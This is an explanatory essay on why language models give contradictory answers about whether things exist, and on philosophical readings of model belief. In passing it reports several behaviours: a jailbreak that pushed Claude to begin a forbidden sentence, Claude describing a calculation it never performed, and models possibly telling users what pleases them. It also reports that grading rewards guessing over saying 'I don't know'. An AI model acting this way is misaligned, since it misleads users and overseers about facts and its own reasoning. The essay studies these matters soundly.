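# When a language model contradicts itself about whether something exists, and what that shows about its beliefs

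## Existence questions and how the answers change

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can give opposite answers when asked whether something exists. "Methods in Intelligent Human" sounds like an academic conference, but as far as anyone can tell, no such conference has ever met. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented the name to test how models handle things that do not exist. Their program took a common pattern ("Methods in") and a rarer phrase that carries the subject ("Intelligent Human") from the names of real conferences in Wikidata, a public database, and joined them. The result resembles the name of a real conference, "Computational Methods in Systems Biology". When asked a question about the invented name, Gemma 3-12B, a model from Google, answered as if the conference were real.

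Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether there is a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human, and it says no. The next day, the user asks in a new chat what the conference covers and gets a confident paragraph about its topics and history. (This pair is an illustration; Jung and Gonen print only one reply for this name.) The contradiction raises the question of what, if anything, the model took to be true.

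An existence question is one whose answer settles whether a thing exists or an event happened. A session is one conversation with a model, starting from an empty history. A flip is a pair of opposite answers from one model to the same existence question, with the question's meaning and date held fixed.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a very large formula. Training sets its billions of internal numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. Given some text, the formula returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

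Suppose the model starts its answer to the question about the conference with "No" with probability 0.6, "Yes" with probability 0.3, and an opening such as "I'm not sure" with probability 0.1. Asking the question in ten new sessions with identical wording would then produce about six noes and three yeses. The yes-rate is the share of yeses over many repetitions, here 0.3. This variation is easy to produce with real models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, each time telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

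The first word of an answer strongly affects the rest, because every later word has to follow from it. After "Yes", the most likely continuation is a description. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which traced part of the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports a related effect. After a trick led the model to start a sentence that its safety training should have prevented, pressure to stay grammatically coherent made it finish the sentence before changing course.

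Still, a model that writes one word at a time can settle some things in advance. In the same work, the model was composing a couplet and had the rhyme "rabbit" ready before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed the idea of a rabbit, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So when an answer begins with "No", we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model picked that word more or less at random or had already worked something out.

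The text that goes into the formula is also longer than what the user typed. Hidden instructions from the company that runs the chatbot usually come first; they may give today's date, say, or ask for short answers. Then comes everything that user and model have written in the session so far. Many models also write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, and since the answer continues that text, two different runs of reasoning can end in two different verdicts. (The reasoning is not always a true account of the computation. Asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which Anthropic found no trace.)

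Finally, the chatbot may search the web and add what it finds to the text. Jung and Gonen noticed that the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude now do this, and that it often keeps them from describing a made-up thing, probably because the search finds nothing.

Two sessions with the same model therefore share the same weights, including whatever those weights retain from training. The random draws, the wording of the prompt, the hidden instructions and the search results can all differ. Companies can also update a model without changing the product name, so even the weights may differ.

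### Kinds of existence question

"Methods in Intelligent Human" is the simplest kind of case, something invented for a test. Even here, non-existence is hard to prove. Jung and Gonen discarded every name that appeared in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books and papers containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens. But the collection stops in 2023, and a small workshop may not appear in it. Researchers also cannot be sure what a model was trained on. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used names generated from letter statistics and removed those that matched existing ones, but still cautioned that the researchers could not guarantee that none of the names appeared in the training data, which they could not fully inspect.

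People have written at length about fictional things, but not about invented ones. Neither Bikini Bottom, the undersea town of the cartoon character SpongeBob, nor the made-up city of Norminsk exists, but a model has probably come across Bikini Bottom thousands of times. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used both names to test whether this difference matters. The researchers first recorded which true statements a model accepted. They then put 100 statements about either fictional or invented things ahead of the same questions and counted how many of the accepted truths the model withdrew. Across 21 open models, the invented statements generally led to more withdrawals, and models often withdrew more than half of what they had accepted. How stable a model's answers are after statements about Bikini Bottom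 is therefore a poor guide to how stable they will be after statements about Norminsk.

Some things used to exist but no longer do. Czechoslovakia broke up at the end of 1992, but decades of text describe it in the present tense, and a model learns from that text too.

Events after the end of training pose the opposite problem. *What's New In Unicode 18.0* (Broni, 2026) reports that the Unicode Consortium, which standardises characters for computers and phones, approved a lighthouse emoji and a pickle emoji on 16 September 2026. A model whose training text stops in 2025 cannot have learned of the approval from that text. Text from shortly before an event can also mislead. The draft list for the previous year's emoji briefly included an apple core, which never made it into the standard, so a model trained on text about the draft and nothing later would have some reason to report that the emoji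 had been added.

The last kind of existence question concerns things that many people wrongly think exist, such as the seahorse emoji. Unicode has never had one, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), but many people are certain they remember it, and chatbots have made the same mistake. Futurism printed a reply in which GPT-5 offered a unicorn as the seahorse, took it back, and eventually offered the unicorn again as its "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER". duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* relays the suggestion that people and models both generalise to a seahorse because Unicode has so many other sea animals. Another suggested explanation, compatible with the first, is that models repeat claims from their training text, which includes discussions on Reddit, as heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* points out.

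Newer models may well no longer make this mistake. On *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a page by the vendor Opper, five models, including GPT-5.4, all answered no. But that is one round of answers to one famous question, and much had already been written correcting the mistake by then.

### Why "no" is the harder answer

Nobody publishes a page saying that an invented conference, such as Methods in Intelligent Human, does not exist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the underlying reason this matters: in the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, which has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model therefore sees examples of fluent language but hardly any evidence of which claims are false.

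Absence from the training text does have some effect on a model's predictions. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models of the time correctly gave low probability to impossible events, which hardly occur in text. They had more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, in part because writers leave out the ordinary and dwell on the unusual. An invented conference is one of the harder cases, because it could exist and its name is made of pieces found in real names.

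So a model can answer "yes" from a single remembered fact, but it has to infer a "no" from its failure to recognise the name, which requires an estimate of how much it would have known if the thing were real. This inference is less reliable the more real things the model would also fail to recognise. As a made-up example, suppose half the conference names that users ask about are real, and the model recognises 60% of the real ones and none of the invented ones. Out of 100 names, it then fails to recognise 50 invented and 20 real ones, so if it answers "no" to all 70, it is wrong 29% of the time. In general, if a share *r* of the names is real and the model misses a share *m* of those, the chance that an unrecognised name is real is *rm* / (*rm* + 1 − *r*). For countries, where a model might miss one in a hundred, the formula gives about 1% with the same *r*.

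To see whether a model can tell the two situations apart, researchers have to test it on obscure real things as well as fakes. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish-language models, does this. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians alike, it compares well-known names with obscure real ones and fabricated ones, 42 of each.

Models also have trouble with this inference when they are given the evidence. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, asked models about things a record didn't mention. The right answer is "no" if the record covers everything relevant and "unknown" if it might be partial. Models from three families often treated partial records as complete, and changing the instructions mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, gave models an explicit rule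 for treating missing information. On the cases where the rule changes the right answer, the weakest model scored 18% and the best 99%, so some models can follow such a rule almost perfectly. But no one gives a model such a rule for its own training text, and it cannot search that text for gaps.

Some models have a learned habit of declining to answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found a mechanism that makes the model say by default that it lacks the information. Signals that respond to familiar names switch this mechanism off, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about who or what it refers to, the mechanism wrongly switches off and the model makes something up. The name in the running example seems a good candidate for this error because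 its parts are familiar, though Anthropic did not test it.

Grading also encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. A guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries, but a guess on a yes-or-no question with balanced answers is right half the time, so the incentive to guess is much stronger.

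### When two answers contradict each other

Many answers that sound contradictory are compatible. "Sherlock Holmes exists" is true if it refers to a fictional character and false if it refers to a real man, so a model can call Holmes a famous detective of literature in one session and deny that any such person lived in another without contradicting itself. Dies and colleagues handle this ambiguity by stipulating that claims true only within a story, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific, are neither true nor false of the real world.

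The claim that there has never been a seahorse emoji needs the same care, because it is true of Unicode but not of every device. Matt Sephton, in *Long time no sea* (2026), reported a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a Toshiba word processor from 1988. The manual uses the word "emoji" for these pictures, and the seahorse sits in the row of zodiac animals where the dragon should be.

Opposite answers about whether something exists can both be correct if they are given on different dates, just as they can if they use a word in different senses. The correct answer to "Is there a lighthouse emoji in the Unicode standard?" was no on 15 September 2026 and yes two days later. A model asked on both days would have had to change its answer to be right each time, since repeating the no would have been consistent but wrong.

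One answer must also assert that the thing exists and the other deny it. "No" and "I don't know" differ, but both can be reasonable responses to the same lack of evidence. Many studies count both as abstention, which is any response that declines to give the requested information, whether by denying, doubting or asking for context. Jung and Gonen also include replies that take a name apart and guess at its meaning. If the second session in the running example had said only that "Methods in Intelligent Human" might concern research on human intelligence, it would have asserted nothing about a conference. A description that the user had requested as fiction would also have asserted nothing about one.

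The imagined pair passes these checks. The first question asked directly whether the conference exists. The second was a presupposing question, which takes the conference's existence for granted. An answer that accepts this and describes the conference as fact implies that it exists, and neither a second meaning of the name nor a change of date would reconcile that with the earlier no.

### Belief, credence and disposition

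Believing something, in the everyday sense, means taking it to be true. People expect a belief to last over time and to show in what the believer does as well as says. Someone who believes that a conference exists, for example, might submit a paper to it. Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and express as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when struck. Language models have dispositions, and training can change them with little effect on how often a model answers correctly. OpenAI reports that on a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time and the older o4-mini 1% of the time. Their rates of correct answers were similar, at 22% and 24%.

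A yes-rate also describes a disposition. It differs from a credence, but the two are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that a shop is open will normally say yes every time when pressed for a yes or no, rather than seven times out of ten.

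## Three readings of a changed answer

Suppose again that a model denies in one session that a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human exists, and describes it in the next session. One reading is that the model has no belief about the conference, so neither answer expresses one. Another is that it has a single belief, which at least one answer misstates. A third is that it partly believes the conference exists, in a sense philosophers have tried to make precise.

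The choice of reading matters to anyone who wants to find out what a model believes. If the model has one belief, better questions or measurements should reveal it. If it has a partial belief, better measurements will only describe the mixture more exactly, and if it has no belief, they will have none to find.

### No belief

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues for caution about the word "belief" because the core program in a chatbot predicts words. It continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". The program performs the same operation in both cases, even though Armstrong was a real man and the Shire is a place in a novel. This makes it hard to treat its answers to existence questions as beliefs, since those questions ask whether something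 is real.

Shanahan concludes that knowing which word tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. A model may contain this fact, but so does an encyclopedia, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally believes anything. The model has no way to check its words against the world. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) gives the example of being asked whether a pot is full of water. A person can walk over, look, and answer accordingly, but a simple chatbot cannot. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" applies primarily to cases like this, where people change what they do and say after finding something out.

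On this account a flip needs no special explanation. "Is there a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human?" and "What does Methods in Intelligent Human cover?" are different texts, likely to be followed by different words. People who ask what a conference covers usually have a real one in mind, so a description is a likely continuation. Shanahan's argument doesn't depend on flips, though. It would apply equally to a simple chatbot that always gave the same answer, just as an encyclopedia has no beliefs even if it is perfectly consistent.

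The game of twenty questions illustrates more directly how a model can give an answer without having settled on one beforehand. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a user playing it with a chatbot. The chatbot is supposed to think of an object, and the user tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which it could not do if it had chosen one at the start.

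Shanahan and his co-authors describe the chatbot as playing a character, or more exactly a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. In the running example, one session would contain a character who has never heard of the conference and the other a character who knows it well. These characters have beliefs as characters in a play do, but the program behind them has none. They concede that a chatbot could write its chosen object down in a hidden monologue. Models that reason in writing before they answer can do this, so the game is weaker evidence about them than about the models of 2023.

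Another version of the no-belief reading compares language models to libraries. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that they are a "cultural technology" that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea in detail in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. It easily accounts for contradictions, because a library can hold one book that affirms something and another that denies it without having changed its mind.

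Unlike libraries, language models write new sentences. To answer this objection to the library view, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names drawn at random. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it still means something, because the words and the way they fit together come from text that people wrote. A model could produce a description of Methods in Intelligent Human in much the same way, from many descriptions of real conferences and one unfamiliar name.

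Lederman and Mahowald argue that the library view fails when a model invents a name for something and uses it successfully. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person, and tell them some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though no earlier text had used it for him. A harder case for the library view is a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and then describes it using those names, because nobody can have written about that picture before.

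On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something with it. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people such as the developers, the user or the reader could supply this intention instead of the model. They find problems with every option. For example, if readers were enough, a sentence that the wind happened to blow into the sand would mean something too. The simplest solution is that the model has its own beliefs and intentions, and they count this as some evidence that it does.

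The evidence does not apply straightforwardly to the running example. "Marion Starlight" refers to someone, but there is no conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", so a model that describes it is not referring to anything. The model could have beliefs about a picture it has just drawn and still have none about this conference.

A more general objection is to inferring what a model lacks from what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a system trained to predict words may keep track of what is true because doing so helps it predict. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that anyone who wants to describe models at the lowest level should call them number crunchers. The reasons "next-word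 predictor" is a more useful description may also justify describing models at a slightly higher level.

Shanahan accepts much of this. The 2024 paper explains that he never meant to claim that models are *just* predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. He was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more so as a system gains the ability to see images, fetch web pages, run code, or control a robot. A current chatbot that searches for the conference, finds nothing, and then answers no has changed its answer after finding something out, which is close to the behaviour Shanahan associates with belief.

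The remaining argument is based on the flips themselves. A belief should stay the same when someone rewords the question, and it should guide conduct, but the model's answer does neither. People would also fail a strict version of this test. In a 1941 report by Donald Rugg, many more Americans said that the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy than said that it should "forbid" them. The two questions went to different groups and concerned an opinion rather than a fact, so the result shows only that wording can change answers. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) describes an exchange in which an audience member objects to a speaker's talk of models' "beliefs". The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent.

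Lederman and Mahowald make a similar comparison with slips of the tongue and invented memories, which nobody takes to show that people have no beliefs. They think it matters how extensive the inconsistency is. Suppose a model reads that someone named Lu is a professor of French history and then states, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Saying that the model believes this may still be useful if it lets us predict that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its other answers about Lu contradict each other wildly, the prediction fails, and we lose that reason to attribute the belief. Interpretationists hold that having beliefs is a matter of behaving in ways that beliefs explain well. Lederman and Mahowald would expect them to deny that the model has any beliefs only if its answers were this inconsistent on every question about every subject.

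A defender of the no-belief reading can reply that people who contradict themselves still behave consistently in most other ways. Someone whose opinion on free speech depends on how the question is worded still goes home to the same address every evening. Whether models are similarly consistent is an empirical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, while early models are not necessarily so coherent. It is therefore getting harder to maintain that language models have no beliefs about anything, though it remains quite plausible that a model has no belief about one obscure name.

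### One belief, badly reported

A flip could occur because the model's answers are noisy readings of information it holds internally about the conference. Similarly, a bathroom scale may show 70 kilograms one minute and 71 the next, but nobody doubts that the person standing on it has a weight.

The main support for this comes from research that finds structured information inside models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) relies heavily on an experiment with a small model called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text). Using only these numbers, the probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate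 of 1.7%.

A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, so its internal board helped produce its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite work on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, in which the activations for places and events matched real geography and chronology. They mention less tidy findings, such as evidence that Othello-GPT also relies on many small, separate rules. Still, if a model can track a board that nobody described to it, it could also track whether it has come across a conference.

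Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. One is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the two answers don't belong to one believer. The other is that there is a single believer, but its words sometimes differ from its beliefs. For instance, a model that consistently aims to please its users might tell different users different things. Someone who asks what topics a conference covers evidently wants a list of topics, and such a model will supply one.

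A wrong answer can be an accident, though some call unstable answers evidence of lying. When two sessions contain the same text, including any hidden instructions, the model's activations are identical, apart from tiny rounding differences, until the software randomly draws the first word of the answer. If it draws "No" in one session and "Yes" in the other, the draw caused the difference, and the model cannot have held different views at that moment. This doesn't show that the model held any view, since a probability of 0.3 for "Yes" might reflect a settled no that the model reports imperfectly, or no settled view. The argument also doesn't cover questions worded differently, or models that reason at length first, because then the text differs before the answer begins.

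One worry about this reading is that no answer could count against it, because whatever the model says, someone can insist that it secretly believes the opposite. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a related doubt about whether internal representations can be beliefs if they don't guide behaviour consistently across prompts. They respond that looking inside a model is far easier than looking inside a person, so researchers can check for a belief without relying on what the model says. Researchers call the attempt to get such hidden information out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge". But the check is only meaningful if researchers decide beforehand what would count as finding a belief.

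### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a standard for belief in language models. They explain that the usual ways of measuring human belief don't work well here. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to reveal their real credences, but a model cannot receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and edit every number in a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth. The model would use this representation to mark a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and then to work out what to write.

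Their four conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree and applies to the model's internal representation, not its answers. So for each condition we can ask whether a changed answer shows that the representation fails it.

Accuracy means that the values researchers read from the representation are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, which a representation that was usually wrong could not do. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy on every subject. They compare the task to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. When a model changes its answer about whether a conference exists, at least one of its answers is false, but an obscure conference isn't something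 the model ought to know about. The change violates accuracy only if the model also contradicts itself about well-known facts and the values read from the representation change too.

Coherence requires the values to be logically consistent, or to obey the rules of probability if they are degrees of belief. If the representation gives 0.3 to the statement that the conference exists, it should give about 0.7 to the statement that it does not. The representation should also cover combinations of statements, so that "the conference exists and Paris is in France" gets a value no higher than 0.3. Rewording a statement without changing its meaning should leave its value unchanged.

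A flip seems to break this last requirement, but that depends on where the change happens. If the internal value stays at 0.3 under every wording and only the answers differ, the representation is coherent and the reporting is at fault. If the value jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 when the wording changes from "There is a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human" to "Methods in Intelligent Human is a conference", the representation is not coherent. The measuring method may also be at fault, since Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work that existing probes gave unreliable results when sentences contained negations. They don't expect perfect coherence, which people don't achieve either.

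Their condition doesn't cover how beliefs at different times should fit together. People's beliefs mostly stay the same from day to day, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief in a model requires something similar. This gap matters less than it might seem when comparing two sessions, because each starts with an empty history, which makes the second more like a repeat of the same day than like the next day.

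Uniformity requires one representation that researchers can read in the same way on every subject, whether cities, numbers or conferences. Testing for it takes evidence from inside models, since a single flip has no bearing on it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the pattern marking truth differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe as weakly unfavourable evidence. A model could also track truth with different mechanisms for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that it then had beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of them.

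Use requires the model to draw on the representation, as one draws on a belief, when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the model's output changes. In their example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that representation.

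A flip challenges this condition more than the other three. If the representation marks the conference as non-existent and the model describes it anyway, the representation seems to be unused. But what a model writes also depends on other things. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an honest system and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but would write quite different things based on them. A question that assumes the conference exists might lead a model to describe it even when the model's own information indicates otherwise. The condition would fail if researchers altered the representation and the answers stayed the same.

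So a flip doesn't by itself violate any of the four conditions, and the model may still have one belief that it reports badly. But the flip isn't evidence for this reading either. Supporting it requires measurements that find a representation meeting the conditions for conferences and other obscure things, not only for Othello boards.

### Partial belief

Both of these readings assume that the model either has a belief about the conference or doesn't. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects this assumption for people. On his account, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. His post *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023) gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will go to the fridge if they want a beer, say yes if asked whether there is any, and feel surprised if they find none there.

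Schwitzgebel thinks that having a belief is nothing more than having certain tendencies. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and feel as extraverts do. Something in the brain presumably explains these tendencies, but the tendencies themselves are what make the person an extravert. Since people can have some of the tendencies and lack others, some are neither clearly extraverts nor clearly not. Beliefs work the same way. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers someone who sincerely asserts that all races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act in ways that suggest otherwise. It isn't quite right to say either that this person has the belief or that they lack it.

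Suppose a model answers no in seven out of ten sessions when asked directly whether the conference Methods in Intelligent Human exists. When asked what the conference covers, it describes the topics. It leaves the name out when it lists conferences on human intelligence, but when a user includes the conference in a travel plan, it budgets for the trip. We would expect some of these responses from a model that believes the conference exists and others from a model that believes it doesn't. On Schwitzgebel's account, no further fact about the model's inner workings would show that one set of responses reveals what it really believes and the other is noise.

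The dispositions that matter to Schwitzgebel include conscious experiences, such as the surprise at the empty fridge. If a language model has no consciousness, it could at best be an in-between believer about anything, even the capital of France, and calling its attitude to an obscure conference "in-between" would not distinguish that case from any other. To avoid this problem, he introduces "belief\*", which leaves consciousness out. A language model has a belief\* in a statement only if, among other things, it consistently affirms the statement when asked about it directly and often does so when the statement bears on something else it is writing. The model in the example has neither a belief\* that the conference exists nor a belief\* that it doesn't.

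Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) suggests that degrees of belief, such as a credence of 0.4, don't adequately describe such cases. In the earlier shop example, someone with a credence of 0.5 that the shop is open is unsure in every situation, and may phone ahead before going. An in-between believer can be quite sure it is open in one situation and quite sure it is closed in another, and an average of the two describes neither. Rowbottom's *"In-Between Believing" and Degrees of Belief* (2007) argues that Schwitzgebel has not shown that degrees of belief cannot account for these cases. One could say, for example, that the credence itself changes with the situation. The dispute has practical relevance for models because researchers can test whether one credence predicts both what a model says and what it does.

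A critic might also object that "in-between" merely relabels the contradiction. Schwitzgebel would accept part of this, since he thinks a belief is nothing more than such a pattern. He defends the description on practical grounds. We care what people believe because we care how they will act, what they will feel and what they will infer. A description of the whole pattern covers all of this, whereas "yes" and "no" each leave out half. That seems right for a user, because someone who knows that the model's responses are mixed has good reason not to book a flight based on one of them. The description is less helpful to someone who wants to repair the model, because the same mixture could come from random draws, search results or the wording of the questions.

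Fragmentation, a different account of partial belief, explains more fully where the mixture comes from. In a well-known example from 1982, David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. He thought his beliefs had been divided into fragments that guided him in different situations, so the three never guided him all at once.

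Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have since developed this idea by describing what information a person can access for which purpose. Most English speakers can confirm at once that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but many get stuck when asked for an English word that ends in those letters. They have the information in both cases, but can access it for only one of the tasks. Asking whether they know it is therefore incomplete without naming a task.

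The account fits wording-dependent recall very well. A model that has read about a small but real workshop may recall it when a question mentions the host city, but not when the question gives only the workshop's name. The account fits an invented conference less easily, because the model has no facts about it to recall, only the information that the name is unfamiliar. The model may use that information when asked whether the conference exists, but draw only on its general knowledge of conferences when asked to describe the topics. The denial and the description would then come from different fragments, and each would make sense for its own task.

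If every new wording gets its own fragment, the theory can accommodate any set of answers and predicts nothing. To be useful, it has to work with a small number of fragments and predict which questions will draw on the same one. For instance, it might predict that the model answers no to all direct questions about unfamiliar names but gives a description whenever it is asked for details. Researchers could then test this on names the model has not yet seen. The piecemeal tracking of truth that Herrmann and Levinstein mention is the kind of internal arrangement that could produce such a pattern.

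People can also repair fragmented beliefs. When Lewis brought his together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast to southwest. A user can try the same with a model by pasting both answers into one session and pointing out the conflict. If the model settles on one answer, the repair lasts only for that session unless the model has some added form of memory.

### What each reading predicts

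A single changed answer fits all three readings, so telling them apart takes a pattern of evidence. The easiest way to begin is to ask the same question many times. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot making something up will give widely varying answers when the software regenerates its reply, while one whose weights contain a falsehood will repeat it with little variation. Their example is a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, which keeps naming France as the champion.

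Repeatedly asking for a detail that the name doesn't give away is a better test than repeating a yes-or-no question, which allows little variation. Ten descriptions of Methods in Intelligent Human might all mention human intelligence because the name suggests it, but ten different founding years would indicate that the model was making them up. Even a consistent answer doesn't prove that the model believes it. Shanahan and his co-authors regard even the repeated error about France as role-play, in which the model plays someone who sincerely holds an outdated belief.

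The rest of the evidence for telling the readings apart has to come from rewording the question, measuring inside the model, and watching its later actions. An action here means something the model does with the supposed fact, such as putting the conference in a calendar or leaving it out. The table shows what to expect on each reading, with the two accounts of partial belief in separate rows. These expectations are tendencies, and several overlap.

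| Reading | Repeated askings | Rewordings | Internal measurements | Later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | Invented details vary widely; phrases common in the training text may still recur | Answers follow whatever usually comes after such wording | No representation of the thing's existence that holds across wordings and shapes the answers | Depend on the wording of the task, with no steady link to earlier answers |
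| One belief, badly reported | Answers scatter around one verdict, or lean away from it for a reason such as pleasing the user | Answers may change, but the underlying verdict does not | One verdict under all wordings; altering it alters the answers | Mostly fit the internal verdict, even when the spoken answer does not |
| Partial belief: in-between | Often mixed, with no answer that counts as the real one | Mixed | Could explain the mixture, but could not show that one side of it is the real belief | Mixed, some fitting a yes and others a no |
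| Partial belief: fragments | Fairly steady for any one wording | Change from one kind of task to another, in the same direction each time | Different information in play for different tasks | Match the answers given in similar tasks |

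## Chance, search tools and the model itself as causes

A chatbot could reverse its answer about whether the conference Methods in Intelligent Human exists because of random sampling, a web search that ran in only one session, or an overnight update. Any of these could cause a reversal whether the model has a firm belief about the conference, a partial belief or none. The reversal is evidence about belief only once someone has ruled these causes out, which takes more than two sessions.

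### Random draws

The probabilities behind each draw come from scores called logits, one for every possible token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out the usual formula: divide each logit by the temperature, raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to that power, and scale the results so that they add up to 1. With only two candidate tokens, as Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, point out, the probability of one of them is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of the gap between the two logits. If *g* is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and *T* is the temperature, then

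*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*))

If the model might also start with something else, such as "I'm not sure", the formula gives the share of "Yes" answers among those that start with "Yes" or "No".

A model whose logit for "yes" is 0.4 higher than its logit for "no" slightly prefers yes. It answers yes 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 69% of the time at temperature 0.5. For a yes-rate of *p*, two sessions disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 48% at temperature 1 and 43% at temperature 0.5. Two flips of a fair coin would differ 50% of the time, so anyone who compared only two sessions could hardly tell this model from a coin. With a logit gap of 4, the model answers yes 98% of the time at temperature 1, and two sessions disagree only 3.5% of the time.

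The example adds a reason not to read a yes-rate as a credence. Lowering the temperature raised the rate from 60% to 69% without changing the weights or the gap, and it would be odd to conclude that this setting had made the model more confident that the conference exists. The gap is a better candidate for a credence because it doesn't depend on the temperature. But it is still a preference between two words, and a model could prefer "Yes" because agreeable answers were common in its training.

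*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) quotes figures from a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same version contradicted its earlier answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Those figures are averages over whole sets of tasks, so the rate for a question about an obscure conference may differ.

Chance seems to affect a model's answers more when the model has little information to draw on. *GhostCite* (2026) had models repeatedly suggest references on a topic and scored how often titles recurred, from 0 if none did to nearly 1 if the same few kept appearing. Real papers scored up to 0.58 on average, and invented papers no more than 0.23. This fits the suggestion by Shanahan and his co-authors that made-up details vary more than remembered ones.

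### Variation at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so with a gap of 0.4 it would answer yes every time. But even at temperature 0, commercial services still return different texts for the same prompt.

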